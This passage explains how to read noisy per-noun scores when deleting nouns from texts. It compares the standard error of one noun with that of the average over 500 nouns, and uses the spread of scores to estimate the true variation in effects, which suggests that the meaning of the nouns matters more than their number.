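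A single noun's score isn't reliable here. If the starting noise accounts for half the variance in scores, the standard error of a noun's score is 0.25 standard deviations, far larger than the effects that matter. The average over all 500 nouns is much more precise. If a noun's average effect varies between texts by 0.3 standard deviations, the standard error of the overall average is about 0.03.

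If that average is clearly negative, the curve slopes in the right direction. If it's zero or positive, the curve is misleading, and deleting nouns won't help on average.

The spread of the scores is just as useful, because it indicates how much the effect varies. Noise alone would give the 500 scores a standard deviation of 0.25. If the actual figure is 0.40, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.31 (the square root of 0.40² − 0.25²). Some nouns would then help a good deal and others hurt, even if the average is close to zero. The number of nouns would therefore be the wrong feature, and the next proxy should describe what the nouns mean. Sorting the scores by noun would be a good start, since "rain" and "letter" might help sad texts while "cake" and "confetti" hurt them.
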